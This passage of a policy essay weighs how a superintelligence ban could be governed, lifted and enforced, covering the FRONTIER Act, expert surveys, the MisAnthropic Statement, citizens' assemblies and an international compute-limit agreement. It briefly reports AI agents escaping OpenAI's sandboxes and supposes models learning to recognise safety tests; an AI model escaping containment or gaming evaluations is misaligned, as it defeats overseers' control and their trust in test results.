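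The political objection is harder to answer. A government that wants powerful AI for its own purposes is not a neutral judge of it. Executive Order 14409 is meant to enhance America's "global AI dominance" as well as its security, and the Congressional Research Service explains in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a means of attack. The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so a model that alarmed its director might also appeal to them as a tool. The United States faced a similar conflict with nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated until the 1970s, when Congress split the two jobs and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

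Even a separate agency may not stay independent. Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners in June 2025. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter*, a case about a president's power to remove such officials, have weakened the independence of federal agencies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary whom the president can fire at will would make the final decision, and could suspend a critic's model while leaving a donor's alone.

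The bill's written findings and court hearings would make the first of these abuses risky. They would do almost nothing about the second, since nobody goes to court over an order that the Secretary didn't issue. Requiring two separate bodies to approve each model would help more. If each wrongly approves a dangerous model 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will do so only 4% of the time. But this rule would also block more safe models. If each body wrongly rejects a safe model 10% of the time, the pair will reject 19% of safe models. Their mistakes also won't be independent if both bodies answer to the same president.

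Secrecy makes political abuse harder to detect. If a benchmark is classified, the public can't tell whether the NSA director judged two companies' models by the same standard. Some secrecy is necessary, because a published set of hacking problems would end up in training data and might give attackers ideas. But an examination board can keep its questions secret while publishing the syllabus, the pass mark and the results. The White House could have done something similar with its August framework, which mostly covers how companies and officials are supposed to cooperate and seems unlikely to help attackers.

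Laws can also fall behind AI development. Duball quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson telling reporters that the ideas in an earlier House report on AI had been "rendered obsolete". The usual reply is that a law should create powers and let officials update the details. The FRONTIER Act would do this for safety frameworks by having the Under Secretary review their minimum requirements every year. Its coverage rule is less flexible, since officials could raise the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations but not lower it. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with a fifth of the computing power, the model might not be covered until Congress changed the law.

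Governments will also be slow in an emergency. A verifier would have up to 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce about an imminent catastrophe, and the Secretary would then have to consult an official and write an order. The company would therefore still be responsible for stopping a run in the first few minutes, though the government could decide whether the run restarts.

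## Scientific consensus and public consent as conditions

Under the Future of Life Institute's Statement, the ban on superintelligence could be lifted only once there was broad scientific consensus that developers would build it "safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in, so no single government could lift it on its own. To apply the consensus condition, someone has to decide who counts as an expert, what share of experts must agree and on what, and how to measure their agreement.

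Several groups could claim to be the experts. Machine-learning researchers know how models work, but most have never studied how one might escape control. Safety researchers have, though many entered the field because they already thought AI was dangerous. The choice of group greatly affects the answer. In 2023 the median AI researcher in one survey put a 5% probability on AI causing human extinction or something similarly permanent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% on nearly the same question among people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard. Government officials could also be counted as experts, and dozens of current and former US officials in one survey saw at least a 10% chance that humans lose control of AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*).

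The exact claim that scientists are asked to agree on matters just as much. The claim that superintelligence "will be done" safely is partly a forecast about how companies will behave. A scientist who believed that a safe method existed might still doubt that a company in a hurry would use it. Scientists could more easily assess a narrower claim, such as that a particular system has less than a one-in-a-million chance each year of escaping its operators' control.

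### What surveys of experts have found

In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran the best-known survey. It invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 (roughly 14%) took part.

In the summer of 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed a survey to 99,516 people who had published AI papers (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed amount to 4.3% of the people invited.

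*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts gave anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and revised their answers. Experts who had misunderstood a definition could correct the mistake, so the remaining disagreement was more likely to be real.

| Survey | Answers to this question | Question | Result |
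|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 | Probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 3,718 | The one thing about AI that worries you most | Existential risk 3%, alignment and control 4% |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 experts on the panel | Probability of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years, if nobody adds new safeguards | Mean 21.5% |

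These results conflict less than they seem to. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Saeri and colleagues also counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a bad hurricane can cost that much, so their 21.5% is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues' survey is the largest of the three, but it took place two years before AI agents escaped from OpenAI's sandboxes, so some respondents might answer differently now.

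The wording of the questions is also in dispute. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. He thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that framing affected answers in earlier surveys, so the group asks similar questions in several ways. If a survey were used to decide whether a company could go ahead, everyone involved would want control over how the questions were worded.

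Low response rates are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to prove a consensus. Suppose 95% of the people who answer a survey agree that a system is safe, but only 7.6% of those invited answer. The share of all invited experts who agree could be as low as

$$0.076 \times 0.95 \approx 7\%$$

if everyone else disagrees, or above 99% if everyone else agrees. Neither extreme is likely, but people with strong opinions may be the keenest to reply.

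An average can also hide disagreement. If half of a panel put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other half at 42%, the mean would be 21.5%, a figure nobody on the panel believed. Saeri and colleagues' 95% confidence interval, from 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely they estimated the average, not how closely the experts agree.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is a majority but not a consensus, and it does not show what would persuade those researchers to let development resume.

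### What a thousand signatures can show

People can also show agreement by signing a statement. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on public sale, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, using its reputation for safety to attract investors, and weakening its safety pledges. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories six days later.

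The signers have little else in common. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, signed alongside Émile Torres, a leading critic of Verdon's movement, and Nate Soares, whose institute wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told reporters that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). This variety gives the charge some weight, because one camp's prejudices can't explain why the others signed. Parts of the charge are also easy to confirm, since Anthropic did withdraw its unilateral commitments to pause.

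But the signers agree on much less than the list suggests. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, attributes the range of names partly to vague wording, and reports that Verdon worries that Anthropic will lock other companies into safety requirements. Soares would presumably want those requirements to be far stricter, so the two would give Anthropic opposite advice on how to become a safe company. Other signers include novelists, pure mathematicians and a former prime minister of Nepal, few of whom can have examined Anthropic's safeguards. Signing also doesn't commit anyone to the view that Anthropic is worse than its rivals. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed, has said his concerns go beyond Anthropic.

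A list of names also leaves out everyone who declined to sign. A thousand people, even if all were AI researchers, would be only 0.6% of the 165,226 people O’Donovan and colleagues identified as having written AI papers. Nathan Lambert, an advocate of openly released models, believes that Anthropic seeks power but found the statement too strong to sign. Hendrycks says that many AI safety groups agreed in private but felt they couldn't sign without risking relationships or future funding. If so, the list understates the agreement, but outsiders can't check this.

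It is much easier to agree that something is unsafe than that it is safe. Suppose ten critics each see a different fault in an AI system. All ten can sign a statement calling it unsafe, but they would call it safe only after all ten faults had been dealt with. The Statement on Superintelligence makes lifting a ban depend on agreement that the technology is safe, so how easily campaigners collect signatures against AI companies is a poor guide to how soon scientists could agree to lift it.

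### Assessments that scientists write together

A written assessment can explain how strong the evidence is and where experts disagree. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 30 people write it under Yoshua Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for it. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. Experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations then review a full draft, as do senior advisers and representatives of industry and civil society. Reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI commented on the 2026 edition.

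None of these reviewers can veto the text. Bengio and colleagues decide which comments to use, and the countries' nominees give only technical feedback. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the call for a ban, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a "normal" technology. Their role doesn't imply that they endorse the report's conclusions. Where the evidence leaves a question open, the writers give a range of answers. For example, they consider it plausible that AI progress will slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

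The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments much more power. Scientists write its reports, but government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This is slow and can weaken the wording, but governments find it harder to dismiss a sentence they have approved. The IPCC also grades the amount of evidence and the level of agreement separately. This would be useful for AI because a survey could report two very different findings, "high agreement, limited evidence" and "high agreement, robust evidence", as 90% in favour.

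The IPCC also shows how long a consensus can take. In 1990 it considered clear detection of human-caused warming unlikely for a decade or more. It called human influence the "likely" cause of most recent warming in 2001, "very likely" in 2007 and "unequivocal" only in 2021. AI models, unlike the climate, are redesigned every four months, so a consensus about any one model would probably come too late to be useful. Scientists would do better to seek agreement on methods, such as what evidence is enough for each kind of system, and let someone else check each model against them.

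The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, so even an edition that found superintelligence safe wouldn't give anyone permission to build it. A government or an international body would still have to decide what to do with the finding.

### The argument for requiring consensus

The argument for making scientific consensus a condition has five steps:

1. Superintelligence could do irreversible harm to everyone, so nobody could correct a mistaken approval.
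2. Any single judge, whether a company, an assessor or a government, has its own interests and blind spots.
3. Experts with different interests and methods are less likely to make the same mistake than one judge is to make a mistake alone.
4. If the evidence for safety were strong, most of these experts would come to accept it.
5. So if they don't agree, the evidence probably isn't strong enough yet, and developers should wait.

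The third step depends on the experts being independent of one another, but sometimes a whole field shares an error. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT because they assumed that one form of lithium would play almost no part in the reaction. It did react, and the force was 15 million tons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Consulting more physicists who made the same assumption wouldn't have corrected the estimate. AI experts could make a similar mistake if they all relied on one set of tests that a model had learned to recognise. This is a good reason not to treat consensus as proof of safety, but the Statement requires it only as a minimum, and a developer could also have to provide a safety case.

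Employers and funders can also influence what experts say. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, for example, may have made others more careful. Funding can also discourage experts from calling AI safe, since an organisation that exists to warn about AI might struggle to raise money if AI turned out to be safe. One remedy is to report separately the answers of company staff, grant-funded safety researchers and everyone else. If all three groups accept that a system is safe, funding is a less likely explanation for their agreement.

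If 90% of experts have to agree, just over 10% could block a consensus for ever, and some people may be impossible to persuade. The actor Stephen Fry, who signed the Statement, told Hardin that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. No test result could change the mind of a scientist who believed that. The organisers could ask dissenters in advance what evidence would satisfy them, and give less weight to those who answer "none". They would need to do the same with experts whom no evidence could persuade that a system was dangerous.

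The hardest case is one in which the evidence is too thin for anyone to settle the question. Some people think this is itself a reason to wait, and a calculation supports them. Suppose half of the experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone at 10%, and half put it at one in 10,000. Someone who can't tell which group is right should act as though the risk were about 5%. Even someone who is 99% sure that the optimists are right faces a risk of

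$$0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.99 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.11\%$$

which is 11 times the level at which Britain's HSE normally finds a risk to a member of the public unacceptable.

The argument for waiting until experts agree works when they disagree about whether a risk is large or small, but not when they disagree only about whether it is one in ten million or one in a hundred million. It is also weaker if waiting won't produce better evidence, because the delay then has drawbacks and no obvious end. People who want to wait for consensus should therefore be able to describe research that might produce it.

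### What would count as public buy-in

Scientists could agree on the size of a risk without having any right to accept it for other people, so the Statement's second condition isn't redundant. Opinion polls are the easiest way to measure public support. These are the main results of recent American ones:

- Over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI, according to Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, published on 30 October.
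- Americans want to slow the development of AI but not to stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September. Most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.
- In a Public First poll for Politico, which ran from 13 to 15 September, 48% supported a pause on developing more advanced AI on the grounds that existing systems are advanced enough. Another 31% wanted development to continue because of its benefits. 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian state news agency Sputnik, adds that 43% would let the United States fall behind other countries to make AI safer, while 37% would accept the risk to stay ahead.

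The poll questions differ enough that one person could consistently give several of these answers. Someone might oppose companies building superintelligence but accept an international project, or want to slow AI down without supporting a pause. Campaigners can also overstate poll results. The Future of Life Institute's own poll found 5% support for unregulated development, which its president, Max Tegmark, presented as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure counts undecided respondents as opponents.

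The polls are fairly good evidence that strong public buy-in doesn't exist in the United States today. If later polls showed support, they would be much weaker evidence of buy-in, because answering a pollster takes a minute and has no consequences. Opinion could also change suddenly after an accident or a medical breakthrough.

An elected legislature can study a question for months, and voters can remove its members afterwards. But people choose representatives on many issues at once, so a vote for a candidate who supports AI may be about taxes. A referendum gives everyone a say on one question, but the question has to be simple, and companies worth trillions of dollars could pay for one side's campaign.

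A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear from experts and discuss a subject before making recommendations. Its members become much better informed than most voters, but nobody elected them. Ireland combined an assembly with a referendum to decide on abortion. The assembly, made up of 99 citizens and a chair, recommended reform in 2017. A parliamentary committee then examined its recommendations, and 66% of voters approved the change the following year. A country could decide about superintelligence in a similar way if it had a specific proposal to consider and a scientific assessment that assembly members could question.

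### Whether one country can accept the risk for everyone

Even if every American voted for superintelligence, they would be only about 4% of the people a global catastrophe would kill. Their consent is a good reason to let them run a risk that falls on themselves, but it gives people in Malawi no reason to accept the same risk, especially if most of the profits would go to American shareholders.

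Countries impose some risks on their neighbours. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail in Canada damaged crops and forests across the American border. An international tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state has the right to permit serious harm of this kind to another, and Canada paid compensation. But the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of injury. Nobody could produce such evidence before an AI catastrophe, and the catastrophe might leave no survivors to compensate.

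Requiring every country's consent would give almost 200 governments a veto. Some might use it to demand money, and any of them could keep a useful medical technology from everyone else. Requiring approval from a large majority of countries that also represented most of the world's population would be more workable, and a promise to share the benefits would make that approval easier to win. But many of those governments don't answer to their citizens, so their approval might not amount to public consent.

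### Imposing a prohibition and lifting it

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe how countries could carry out the Statement's prohibition. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares's organisation. In their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. Other countries would join because of the danger, the promise of access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, or, if necessary, sanctions.

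The coalition would ban any training run that used more than $10^{24}$ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Training the open model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the coalition's limit. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. To enforce these rules, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and require any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

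Limiting computing power wouldn't be enough by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A model that takes $10^{24}$ operations today would then take $10^{22}$ after

$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 3} \approx 4.2 \text{ years}$$

and anyone could train it without telling the coalition. The agreement would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, with inspectors interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that parts of their plan could help authoritarian governments. They think an uncontrolled race would be worse on both counts.

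Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. There would also need to be strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. They think this might take decades.

Researchers would have earned their clean safety record on systems weak enough for the agreement to allow, so it would be limited evidence that more powerful systems were safe. A single monitored project could at least raise the limit on capability slowly, because it would have no rival to beat unless a country was violating the agreement.

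The proposed conditions don't include a public vote. The Council would start with two members, partly because a small group can change the rules quickly, so in practice the US and Chinese governments would decide when the world was ready. That may be the only arrangement both would accept, but it falls well short of public buy-in. The two governments might also end the ban for a bad reason. If one suspected the other of a secret project, it might prefer to build superintelligence first, whatever the scientists thought.

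Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet, and propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency measures.

Nuclear inspection is the closest precedent. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries haven't diverted nuclear material to weapons, but they don't certify that reactors are safe. In the years before 2011, the agency repeatedly concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material was in peaceful use. It was right, but these inspections didn't assess whether the sea wall at Fukushima was high enough to stop the tsunami that led three reactors to melt down. Chip inspectors could likewise confirm that a country had trained no AI above the limit, but they couldn't tell the Executive Council whether it was safe to raise the limit.
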